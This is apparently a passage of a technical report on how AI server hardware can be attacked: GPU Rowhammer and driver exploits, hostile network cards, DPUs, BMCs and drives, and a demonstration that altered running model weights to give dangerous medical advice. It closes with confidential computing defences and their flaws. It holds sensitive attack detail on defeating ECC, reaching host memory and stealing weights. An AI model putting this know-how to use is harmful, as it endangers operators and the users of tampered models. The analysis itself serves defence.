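The driver flaw was present in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The researchers told NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later told Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice about Rowhammer. The researchers have since published their code.

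### GeForge and GDDRHammer

Two other teams attacked GPU page tables at about the same time, but both relied on the IOMMU being off. With the IOMMU off, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the driver, because a program that controls its GPU page tables can point an entry at any page of host memory and change that page directly.

GeForge, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, corrupts a page directory, one level above the table that GDDRHammer corrupts. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes an account of 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. The attack can give the attacker root access to the host.

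*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports an attack that could read and write all of the GPU's memory and all of the host's, after 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. The paper is clear about this, although news accounts disagree about how much host memory the attack can reach. In the demonstration, the attack read and changed a secret belonging to another program on the CPU, but that program printed the secret's address, which a real victim wouldn't do. The researchers didn't go on to get root access, but someone who can write to all of the kernel's memory could get it.

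The paper's list of test equipment doesn't give the IOMMU setting, which may have contributed to the confusion. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states that both GDDRHammer and GeForge ran with the IOMMU disabled. The attacks should also work in passthrough mode, even though the IOMMU is technically on.

Hu and colleagues also tested far more cards than anyone had before. They flipped bits in 16 of 17 A6000s, so the card in the GPUBreach experiments wasn't unusual. They got no flips on eight cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada.

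### GPUThor and error correction

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer has been to turn on ECC. GPUThor, which appeared in August 2026, showed that this isn't always enough.

The A6000's memory chips, like DDR4 chips, refresh the rows around heavily used ones, so attackers also access many decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks wasted many accesses by using the decoys about as often as the rows meant to cause bit flips. GPUThor directs more of its accesses to the rows that cause flips. In four banks of an A6000 with ECC off, it flipped 57,247 bits, compared with 22 for GPUHammer's method. Finding a usable bit and taking control of the GPU's page tables together took just over a minute, instead of about 22 hours.

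With so many bit flips, several sometimes occur close together. ECC on the A6000 can correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case ECC changes a fourth bit and the GPU continues using bad data.

Lin and colleagues attacked four banks of an A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed. Either kind could lead to root access:

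- **The missed error** let the GPU keep running, so the researchers could use GPUBreach's attack on the driver. This worked with both ECC and the IOMMU on.
- **A detected error** makes the GPU stop every program, but this takes about 10 milliseconds. Until then, the corrupted page table entry still works. That is too short for the attack on the driver, but changing the program's privileges directly in host memory took less than a millisecond. This requires the IOMMU to be off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were usable.

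Preparing the attack took about four days with ECC on, and carrying it out took less than two minutes.

All four attacks have worked on the A6000:

| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | Off | On | All GPU memory, and root on the host |
| GeForge | Off | Off | All GPU and host memory, and root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | Off | Off | All GPU and host memory |
| GPUThor, missed error | On | On | Root on the host |
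| GPUThor, detected error | On | Off | Root on the host |

The attack that defeats both protections relies on a single error in one card. The error probably wasn't a fluke, because the researchers also found two groups of three flips in an A5000 with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access with ECC on for all four models tested, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 were rented cloud cards, and the provider didn't let the researchers turn ECC on.

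Disruption alone is easier to cause. The A6000 had about one detected error per hour of hammering, and each one crashed every program on the GPU until someone reset it. On a shared GPU, an attacker could repeatedly stop other users' work this way.

ECC can also help an administrator notice an attack, because the card counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise is a warning sign. However, the researchers found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it can't identify errors that ECC has corrected wrongly.

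### What about data-centre GPUs?

Large AI servers such as the DGX B300 use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips next to the processor. None of these four attacks has flipped a bit in a GPU with HBM. GPUThor tested one, the A30, and found no flips there or in the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6. It didn't test an H100 or any Blackwell GPU.

This doesn't show that those GPUs are safe. The researchers point out that a card that resists their access patterns may still be vulnerable to better ones. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Rowhammer in HBM2, an older version of this memory. Newer versions have extra error correction inside the chips, which should make attacks harder, but three or more bit flips close together might still get past it.

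According to ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps*, NVIDIA recommends ECC for the A100, H100 and B200 as well as workstation cards. This recommendation isn't evidence that Rowhammer works on all of these GPUs, and the article describes newer models with HBM as apparently immune.

It's also unknown whether the attack works with MIG partitions or in confidential mode, which protects a tenant's data on the GPU from the host. GPUBreach (Lin et al.) lists both as untested. UVM is available with either, so one of the attack's requirements would be met.

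NVIDIA's server GPUs since the A100 can also limit the effects of a detected memory error to the program that ran into it. This should prevent one user from crashing everyone else's work, but it doesn't help with errors that ECC misses.

The driver flaw is probably a bigger concern for AI servers than Rowhammer. GPUBreach repeated the attack on the host with an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080, using simulated bit flips because real ones couldn't be produced, and it worked on both. An attacker who gained control of a data-centre GPU's page tables another way, such as through a firmware bug, might therefore be able to take over the host with the same method.

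### Fixes and NVIDIA's response

The researchers propose several fixes, which would stop the attack at different points:

| Fix | What it would stop | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The driver checks everything the GPU writes | Takeover of the host through the driver | Doesn't protect other programs' data on the GPU |
| The driver keeps page tables away from programs' data | Bit flips in page tables | Has to allow for the real layout of the memory chips |
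| The driver restricts small pages or UVM | Moving page tables to chosen places | Can make some accesses up to 256 times slower, or stop programs that need UVM |
| The GPU adds an integrity code to page table entries | Use of a corrupted entry | Probably needs new hardware |
| Memory chips count accesses to each row | The bit flips themselves | Needs memory that supports it |

Checking what the GPU writes is the most practical way to protect the host, because NVIDIA could add the checks in a driver update. The driver would check a private copy of each message before using it, as a careful driver for any device should. This would also help if an attacker hijacked the GPU without Rowhammer. It wouldn't help a host whose IOMMU is off, because the GPU could change the kernel's memory directly.

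Leaving a gap between the addresses of a page table and a program's data doesn't guarantee a gap between their memory cells. Hu and colleagues found that rows with consecutive addresses may not be next to each other in the chip, while rows with more distant addresses may be.

An integrity code is a message authentication code that the GPU would store with its page table entries. A program that flipped a bit in an entry couldn't produce a matching code, so the GPU would reject the entry. Unlike ECC, this would work no matter how many bits flipped.

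NVIDIA has mainly responded by recommending ECC, both in a July 2025 notice about GPUHammer and to the GDDRHammer researchers. The GPUThor researchers reported their findings on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August to publish. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August and that the researchers planned to release their exploit code on 15 November.

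ECC is still worth using, because it stops the three earlier attacks and makes GPUThor take days to prepare instead of about a minute. But it doesn't fix the flaw in the driver. The GPUBreach paper doesn't name a driver version with a fix, so an operator needs to ask NVIDIA which release, if any, checks the lengths and other values that the GPU supplies. Until then, it is safest to assume any driver from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 has the flaw, whichever NVIDIA GPU is in the server.

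## Which other parts of an AI server could turn hostile?

Network cards, DPUs, BMCs and drives each have their own processor and firmware, and most of them can read host memory by DMA. Researchers have taken over older network cards and management chips and used them to attack the host's operating system. In October 2026, a security firm working with NVIDIA changed a running model's answers by tampering with its server's memory.

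| Part | What runs on it | Host memory within reach | How it gets new firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | The manufacturer's firmware, on small embedded processors | Whatever the IOMMU allows | A tool on the host sends an image. Recent NVIDIA cards check its signature |
| DPU | Network card firmware, plus Linux on Arm processors | Whatever the IOMMU allows | The chip checks signatures on its boot firmware. An administrator can add ordinary software |
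| BMC | Usually Linux on an Arm chip | None by DMA, unless the chip has a suitable PCIe link | Over the management network or from the host. Signature checks vary |
| NVMe drive | The manufacturer's firmware, on several embedded processors | Whatever the IOMMU allows | Standard NVMe commands carry the image. Signature checks vary |

### Network cards

In 2010, Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez of ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, took over a Broadcom network card by sending it malformed packets from another machine. The card's firmware mishandled some packets meant for its remote management feature, which let the researchers run their own code on the card's processor. They then used the card's DMA to take control of the host. The attack worked only if an administrator had turned on the management feature.

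Guillaume Delugré, a researcher at the French company Sogeti, studied the same family of cards that year. He worked out how the firmware operated and wrote a replacement. The card accepted the new firmware because it checked the image for accidental damage but didn't require a signature. Firmware like this stays on the card when an administrator reinstalls the operating system.

Modern cards have a good defence against Delugré's method. NVIDIA signs the firmware for its ConnectX cards, and the card checks the signature before it installs an update. Newer models, including the ConnectX-8, also check the stored firmware each time they start. This second check matters if an attacker has physical access and can bypass the update process by rewriting the card's flash chip directly.

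Signatures don't stop an attack like Duflot and Perez's, though. Their code exploited a bug to run inside the manufacturer's own firmware, which didn't require changing the stored copy. A signature shows where firmware came from but not whether it has bugs. An attacker may also be able to install an older signed version with a known bug, unless the card blocks downgrades.

These experiments used much older hardware, so they don't show that an attacker can run their own code on a ConnectX-8. The RDMA attacks on ConnectX cards exploited predictable keys and missing checks, and did not alter the firmware. In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the ConnectX management interface that let a local attacker change the card's configuration without permission. Changing the configuration gives an attacker far less power than controlling every DMA request the card sends.

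A ConnectX-8 would be an especially valuable target in a GB300 server, where it can read GPU memory without an IOMMU check.

### DPUs that read host memory on purpose

A BlueField-3 DPU has 16 Arm processor cores and its own memory, and runs a full Linux system. The chip checks NVIDIA's signatures on its boot firmware, but an attacker with an administrator's password can log in and install ordinary Linux programs without replacing that firmware.

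Cloud providers often keep control of the DPU when they rent out a whole server, so that the tenant can't change the network's security rules. This also means the tenant can't easily tell what the DPU is doing.

NVIDIA offers security software that uses this separation to look for malware. DOCA App Shield, a library for BlueField cards, reads the host's memory by DMA:

1. An administrator runs a tool on the host that records how its kernel arranges data and which physical addresses contain memory.
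2. The administrator copies this information to the DPU.
3. The DPU reads the host's physical memory and finds the kernel's list of running programs.
4. It follows the host's page tables to find a program's code, then compares the code with a known good version.

DOCA Argus, which NVIDIA announced in April 2025 for AI data centres, also inspects host memory from the DPU. Neither tool needs a security program running on the host during monitoring. Malware that controls the host's kernel could shut down such a program, but it would need a separate attack to reach one on the DPU.

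The idea predates DPUs. In 2004, researchers at the University of Maryland presented Copilot, a PCI card that checked a computer's kernel for unauthorised changes. In 2007, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that software on an AMD machine could make DMA reads return different data from what the CPU read. Malware that controlled the kernel could also configure the IOMMU to block the DPU, although the sudden loss of access would itself be a warning.

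App Shield also conflicts with IOMMU protection. It has to read pages that no driver has mapped for the DPU, and a translating IOMMU blocks those reads. According to NVIDIA's App Shield programming guide, operators should use passthrough mode if the reads cause IOMMU faults. Linux can apply this mode to a single IOMMU group instead of the whole server, which would limit the exception to the DPU and any devices grouped with it.

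Even then, anyone who takes over the DPU can read everything the security software can read, including encryption keys and any model weights in the page cache. App Shield only reads memory, but passthrough mode also allows writes. An operator who uses such a tool assumes that the DPU will be harder to compromise than the host. That may be reasonable if few people can log in to the DPU and it runs little software, but a DPU that also handles networking and storage for tenants gives attackers many more ways in.

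### BMCs

An attacker who controls a BMC can often take over the host without DMA. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. Without source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

Some of the flaws were basic. The BMC compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so its response time revealed how much of a guess was correct. It encrypted stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. Another flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in, and the firmware lacked standard protections that would have made this harder.

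The researchers then reached the host in two ways:

- **Remote keyboard and screen.** They changed the host's startup options and got a command line on its operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, was off. They could have used the BMC to turn it off anyway, unless the firmware settings had a password.
- **The firmware chip.** The BMC could read and write the flash chip that holds the host's firmware and settings. The researchers used this to disable Secure Boot.

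AMI fixed the flaws after NVIDIA reported them. Neither route used DMA. New startup options take effect only after a restart, which interrupts the model and clears the weights from GPU memory. An attacker trying to steal the weights would then have to read them from a drive or wait for the server to load them again. A BMC with DMA could instead read host memory while the model kept running.

Whether it can do that depends on the chip and the motherboard. In 2018, Fabien Périgaud, Alexandre Gazet and Joffrey Czarny showed that HPE's iLO 4, the BMC in many of the company's servers at the time, could do it. They exploited a flaw in iLO 4's web server, then used DMA over PCIe to modify the host's running operating system.

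The AST2500 and AST2600, widely used BMC chips from ASPEED, contain an engine that can copy data between the BMC's memory and the host's over PCIe. A manufacturer may disable this engine or leave out the connection it needs. BMCs also use slower links to the host, such as USB and I2C, which don't normally let them read host memory directly.

A remote screen suggests that the BMC has a PCIe link to the host, because the BMC often contains the server's basic graphics adapter, and the host usually connects to that adapter over PCIe. The link doesn't show that the BMC's firmware can send DMA requests of its own choosing.

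A translating IOMMU can restrict a BMC's DMA just as it restricts a network card's. However, the BMC is already running when the host starts, so it could act before the operating system turns the IOMMU on. BMCs can also change BIOS settings, so a compromised one might turn off the IOMMU at the next restart.

Compromised BMC firmware can also remain on a server after the customer who installed it leaves. In a 2019 experiment called Cloudborne, Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and added a BMC account. When Eclypsium got the same server again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but left the altered firmware. On an AI server, a malicious customer could use the same weakness to attack whoever rented the machine next. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware between customers.

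Researchers keep finding new ways to break into BMCs. Eclypsium reported that flaws in the BMCs of NVIDIA's DGX servers could let a remote attacker install a lasting backdoor. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. In its scans, runZero found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet.

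Using open-source firmware doesn't avoid the problem. The following month, runZero disclosed ways to bypass login and gain higher privileges in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to AMI's firmware (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

### Drives

An NVMe drive does its own DMA. The host puts commands in a queue in main memory and writes to the drive's doorbell. The drive then fetches the commands and moves the data. Malicious firmware could send extra DMA requests in between, and the driver would get no sign of them if its own commands finished normally.

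An older SATA drive sends data to a controller in the host, which performs the DMA using addresses from the operating system. A compromised SATA drive therefore can't choose which host memory to read without also exploiting a flaw in the controller or its driver.

This distinction matters because much of the public research used SATA drives. Jonas Zaddach and colleagues (2013) modified the firmware of an ordinary hard drive so it could replace data as the host wrote it. In work first published in 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel changed the firmware of several solid-state drives to bypass their built-in encryption. Both teams showed that outsiders can understand and alter drive firmware, but neither used a drive to read host memory.

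NVMe has standard commands for sending new firmware to a drive and activating it, but each manufacturer decides whether its drives require that firmware to be signed. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, requires signed firmware in its NVMe drive specification, so a buyer can ask for drives that meet the specification.

A malicious drive can steal the weights stored on it without using DMA. Software encryption on the host prevents this because the drive then holds only encrypted files, but the drive's built-in encryption does not.

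The drive could also change the weights. A server might read the weights file once to check its hash, a short value that changes if the file does, and read it again to load the model. Malicious firmware could return the correct data the first time and altered data the second. Checking the copy that the server loads would catch this, but not a change made in memory afterwards.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

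Eclypsium exploited that later stage. Its 29 October 2026 report describes an "integrity gap" between the files an operator checks and the state of the running model, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Once the weights and system prompt are in host or GPU memory, a component with enough access can change them without touching the original files.

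Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, which used an NVIDIA computing platform. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report, describes two results. In one, a model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan after the researchers remotely altered its weights. In the other, a tampered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate medical care. The attack could take less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

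These changes are harder to notice than the damage in the GPUBreach experiments, which left image-recognition models almost useless. A model that gives bad advice on one subject could pass ordinary tests on everything else. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a small change could also make a model write code that uses unsafe software components or weakens security certificate checks.

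*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting, says that the attacker needs access to the server's DPU or BMC and that certain protections have to be off. With DPU access, the attacker could read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

That account doesn't mention DMA. DMA is the most likely method for the DPU, because a DPU normally uses it to read and write host memory. It is less clear whether the BMC used DMA, because the BMC could have given the attacker a way into the host's operating system instead.

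NVIDIA's spokesperson reportedly said that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this kind of attack. If those protections include the IOMMU, the reply is reasonable for a server with address translation enabled, but not for the many AI servers that run the IOMMU in passthrough mode.

Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a platform that monitors firmware in AI data centres, and it joined Inception, NVIDIA's startup programme, in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). This is a reason to look at the conditions of the demonstration as well as the headline, though it doesn't make the demonstration wrong.

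Geller notes that the host is an easier target than the DPU or BMC. An attacker with administrator rights on an ordinary host can change the model from there. Going through the DPU or BMC is more useful to an attacker who has reached the management network but not the host, or who wants to avoid the host's security software.

### Swapped and tampered cards

An attacker can also compromise a card before it reaches the data centre. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding surveillance implants and sending it on. This requires far more resources than a remote attack, but model weights could be valuable enough for a government to try it.

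Counterfeits are a more ordinary problem. In 2020, the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco network switches that had stopped working after a software update. The counterfeiters had bypassed the checks that should have prevented the switches from running Cisco's software. F-Secure found no backdoor, so the motive was probably money. Still, an attacker could use the same methods to hide malicious code.

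It's hard to tell how common tampering is in AI hardware. Eclypsium says some AI data-centre equipment arrives with tampered or counterfeit components, but it sells a product for finding them. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) also describes counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. A counterfeit chip may be just a cheaper or used part with a false label, so these reports don't show how many counterfeits contain malicious code.

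Public accusations can also be wrong or impossible to confirm. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on Supermicro server motherboards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

A swapped card can report a false model number. Device attestation, in which a card uses a secret key to prove its identity, is meant to solve this. A genuine card may still have been tampered with, so its firmware needs checking too.

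### Attacks outside the laboratory

The clearest everyday example of hostile DMA hardware is the PCIe board that some video game players install to cheat. It reads the game's memory and sends it to a second computer, which shows the player where opponents are. The board often imitates an ordinary device such as a network card. Researchers at the game company Riot Games were looking at DMA protection because of these cheats when they found that some motherboards failed to start the IOMMU properly.

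Cheaters own the computers they attack, so they can install the board and change the BIOS settings, which someone trying to steal weights from a data centre usually can't do.

Attackers have also used malicious firmware on real targets:

- **Drives.** In 2015, the security company Kaspersky described a spying group it called Equation, which could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. The malware could survive reformatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system.
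- **BMCs.** In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malicious firmware in HPE iLO chips. It repeatedly wiped the servers' disks and prevented firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded.

The second case involved iLO 4, the same generation that Périgaud and colleagues had used to reach host memory. Amnpardaz described an attack on disks, so its report doesn't show that the malware used DMA.

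Attackers have also exploited at least one of the BMC flaws in AMI's firmware. Cybersecurity News reports that in June 2025 the US government added CVE-2024-54085, which lets an attacker bypass the login remotely, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing means the government had evidence of real attacks, but it doesn't identify the victims or what the attackers did with their access.

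A theft of model weights by DMA could easily go unreported. The reads wouldn't appear in the host's ordinary logs, the model would keep working, and a company that discovered the theft might not announce it.

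## Do confidential computing and device attestation close these paths?

Confidential computing can keep a hostile network card or drive from accessing model weights in host memory, even if the attacker controls the hypervisor. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the host's administrator, the hypervisor and ordinary devices. On current NVIDIA GPUs, however, network cards also lose direct access to protected GPU memory, which can make communication between servers many times slower. The protection also depends on security firmware inside the CPU, and researchers have broken AMD's version several times.

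### How a confidential VM keeps devices out

AMD's SEV-SNP divides a confidential VM's memory into private and shared pages. The Reverse Map Table (RMP) records who owns each page of physical memory (AMD, 2023). Only the VM can write to its private pages, and the CPU encrypts them with that VM's own key. Shared pages count as the hypervisor's.

The IOMMU uses the same table. Suppose the physical page at 24F3A6000 is now a private page of a confidential VM, and the network card at 17:00.0 tries to write to it. The IOMMU translates the address in the request as usual, then looks up the physical page in the RMP. SEV-SNP treats an ordinary device like host software, so the card doesn't match the page's owner and the IOMMU blocks the write. A malicious hypervisor can't bypass this check by mapping the page for the card, because the check is separate from the page tables. For a card that uses ATS,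 the IOMMU would also have to check addresses that the card marks as already translated.

The VM still needs to use the network and its drives, but the hardware allows it to exchange data with them only through bounce buffers in shared pages. When a packet arrives, the network card writes it to a shared page, and the VM copies it to a private one.

The host can read anything the VM copies into a shared page, so the VM has to encrypt data before it leaves private memory, for example with TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for files. If the weights are on an encrypted disk that only the VM can unlock, the drive and the host's page cache hold only ciphertext, and the plaintext first appears in the VM's private memory.

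An RDMA network card can't reach private pages either, so a stolen rkey only gives access to whatever the VM has put in shared pages. But a program that puts plaintext weights in a shared buffer for a fast transfer exposes them to the host as well as to the network.

Linux won't turn on SEV-SNP if the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode. An operator who follows AMD's advice to use passthrough for Instinct GPUs therefore can't run SEV-SNP confidential VMs on the same server without changing the setting.

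With TDX, Intel's equivalent, the CPU reserves some encryption keys for confidential VMs and rejects requests from ordinary devices that try to use them. Those devices can reach only the pages that a VM has shared, so TDX also needs bounce buffers.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation that extends a confidential VM's protection to the GPU, where the weights have to be in plaintext. NVIDIA has published few details of how the mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studied it by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and watching their traffic with an H100.

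When the mode starts, the driver inside the VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. Weights should then reach the GPU like this:

1. The VM encrypts a block of weights and puts it in a staging buffer, a shared area of host memory.
2. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the block by DMA.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has changed the block, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory.
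4. The GPU's processing cores work on the weights there. Once they have used the protected region, the GPU blocks them from memory outside it.

The GPU also stops the host from reading the protected region through the GPU's BARs. This should block a network card behind the same switch too, because the card would have to use the same BARs.

Confidential mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register range, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 reads (0.02%) still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those 1,042 are dangerous.

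The researchers then looked for leaks in each kind of traffic between the VM and the GPU:

| Traffic | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|
| Driver commands | The contents are encrypted, but the headers and queue positions aren't. The host can follow the progress of calls and may be able to reorder, repeat or skip them |
| The driver's own memory transfers | Large transfers take longer, which may reveal their size |
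| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when the GPU records a fault |
| Unified virtual memory | The queue positions and completion signals of a setup channel are in plaintext |
| Memory clearing | The host can see the commands and change the signal that reports completion |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source |

None of these leaks revealed weights, but they could help a malicious host work out what a model is doing or disrupt it. The researchers recommended that NVIDIA encrypt the remaining details. The biggest gap in the analysis is in the CUDA row, because CUDA carries the weights. The researchers expect CUDA to encrypt them as described above but couldn't confirm every step.

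Encrypting driver commands might also make GPUBreach's attack on the host harder, though this is still untested. The attack relied on forging messages to NVIDIA's driver, and a user's program on the GPU wouldn't have the encryption key.

### Protected PCIe in eight-GPU servers

NVIDIA's first software for confidential mode let a confidential VM use only one GPU, which isn't enough for a large model. A later mode, Protected PCIe, lets one VM use several GPUs in the same server. On the H100, it needs driver version 570 and CUDA 12.8 or newer, as well as a firmware update.

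Protected PCIe encrypts data that crosses PCIe but not data that moves between GPUs over NVLink and NVSwitch. NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons. An attacker who could tap those links, or control an NVSwitch, could read or change what the GPUs send each other.

Such an attack would usually require physical access to the inside of the server. When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU keeps its own part of the weights and mostly exchanges intermediate results with the others, so NVLink traffic isn't the easiest source of weights. But some systems copy weights from one GPU to another when loading a model, and those copies would cross the links in plaintext. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to add NVLink encryption with the Blackwell generation.

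### GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode

GPUDirect RDMA requires a network card to read GPU memory through a BAR, which confidential mode prevents. Gu and colleagues note that, as of driver version 590, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still send all confidential data through staging buffers.

| GPU generation | Has confidential mode? | Can a network card directly access protected GPU memory? |
|---|---|---|
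| Ampere (A100) and older | No | – |
| Hopper (H100) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Not with driver 590. NVIDIA plans direct device access, which also needs support from the CPU and Linux |

Without the direct route, sending data to a GPU in another server takes much more work. The sending GPU encrypts the data into a staging buffer. The CPU decrypts it in the VM's private memory, encrypts it again for the network and puts it in a shared page for the network card to read. The receiving server repeats these steps in reverse.

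The CPU's encryption speed can become the bottleneck. In 2023, NVIDIA measured about 4 GB/s between a CPU and an H100 in confidential mode. Yan measured about 49 GB/s for GPUDirect RDMA with a 400 Gb/s card, roughly 12 times as fast. Newer CPUs and drivers may narrow the gap, but each server would have to keep up with eight 800 Gb/s cards to match a DGX B300 without confidential mode.

How much confidential mode slows a job depends on how much data the job moves. A model that fits in one server may lose little speed, because it loads its weights once and then exchanges only prompts and answers. Training across many servers would slow down far more, because the GPUs constantly send data to each other. Operators are therefore most likely to give up confidential mode on their largest clusters.

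### Admitting a device to private memory

A newer approach lets a confidential VM accept particular devices and give them DMA to its private memory. It combines three standards: SPDM proves the device's identity, IDE encrypts its PCIe link, and TDISP controls when the device may join the VM. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO, and it works like this:

1. **Identity.** A security processor inside the AMD CPU opens an SPDM connection to the device. The device provides certificates that identify it and its manufacturer, and the two sides agree on keys to protect the rest of the conversation.
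2. **Link encryption.** They use this connection to set up keys for IDE. Only the device and the root port have these keys, so a switch or hostile card between them can't read the data, alter it unnoticed or pretend to be the device.
3. **Locking.** The security processor locks the part of the device that the VM will use, which is often one virtual function. TDISP forbids changes to the locked part's configuration, including its BARs, so the hypervisor can't alter it after the VM has checked it.
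4. **Inspection.** The VM examines the device's certificates, a signed report on its firmware and settings, and a description of where its registers are. It then decides whether to accept the device.
5. **Binding.** If the VM accepts, the security processor records which VM the device belongs to in a new table, indexed by requester ID. The hypervisor can't write to this table.
6. **DMA.** When the device sends a request, the IOMMU finds the device's VM in the table and treats the request as if that VM had made it. The request now passes the RMP check, and the data goes straight to private memory.

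An accepted device still can't reach another VM's private pages, because the RMP lists a different owner for those pages. The VM can also set up its own page tables for the device and clear old translations from the IOMMU without going through the hypervisor, so it can limit a network card to the buffers it needs, much as an ordinary kernel does.

Direct access also brings back the risks of page sharing and late invalidation, which bounce buffers prevent. If an accepted network card's firmware later becomes malicious, the card could exploit these weaknesses to attack the VM's kernel.

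IDE may also make the short route between a network card and a GPU harder to use. In AMD's design, each device shares its keys only with the root port. Traffic between two devices would therefore have to go up to the root port for decryption, unless the devices could set up their own encrypted connection.

### What hardware and Linux support

Linux can now set up the encrypted link on AMD servers, but when version 6.19 came out in February 2026, the standard kernel couldn't yet complete the later steps for attaching a device to a confidential VM. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* lists device authentication, link encryption (IDE) and a first driver for AMD's SEV-TIO, but only a skeleton of the code for attaching devices.

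| Platform | Hardware | Encrypted link in Linux | DMA to private memory in Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | EPYC 9005 processors | Since 6.19 | Patches posted in February 2026 |
| Intel TDX Connect | Xeon 6 processors with performance cores | Patches posted for review | Planned after link encryption |
| Arm CCA | Optional extension to Arm's design | In development | In development |

Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* patches (February 2026) let a confidential VM check a device's TDISP report, and they stop Linux from forcing accepted devices to use bounce buffers. Newer kernels may include this work, so an operator should check the exact kernel version rather than rely on the processor's feature list. The device must also support TDISP, which for GPUDirect RDMA means both the GPU and the network card.

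### Flaws in the link encryption standard

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in IDE. The flaws were in the standard itself, so a product that followed it correctly could still be vulnerable. Four Intel employees found them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

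| Flaw | What can happen |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | An attacker changes the order of encrypted packets, and the receiver uses out-of-date data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A read takes too long and its sender reuses the tag for a new read. A late reply to the old read can then pass as the answer to the new one |
| CVE-2025-9614 | A device moves from one VM to another while an old write is still on its way, and the write takes effect in the new VM |

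The third flaw matters most to cloud providers, which regularly move devices between customers. None of the flaws gives an attacker the encryption key, but AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that two of them could expose data as well as corrupt it.

These flaws are hard to exploit because an attacker needs physical or very low-level access to the PCIe link and has to create exactly the right pattern of traffic. AMD rated each flaw 1.8 out of 10 for severity and said its EPYC 9005 processors may be affected. The CERT notice also lists Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. The standards body behind PCIe has issued corrections, which manufacturers can include in firmware and hardware updates.

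The disclosure came before Linux 6.19 added IDE support, which limited the damage. An operator who starts using IDE now should still ask the server maker whether its firmware includes the fixes.

### Mior

Mior, an attack that became public in November 2026, did far more damage to SEV-SNP. Researchers at ETH Zurich used a graphics card to get past the RMP, the table that is supposed to keep devices and the hypervisor out, as The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes.

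When a server starts SEV-SNP, the CPU's security processor fills in the reverse map table (RMP) in main memory. Researchers changed the routing inside the CPU so that the security processor's reads and writes went to the graphics card's memory instead.

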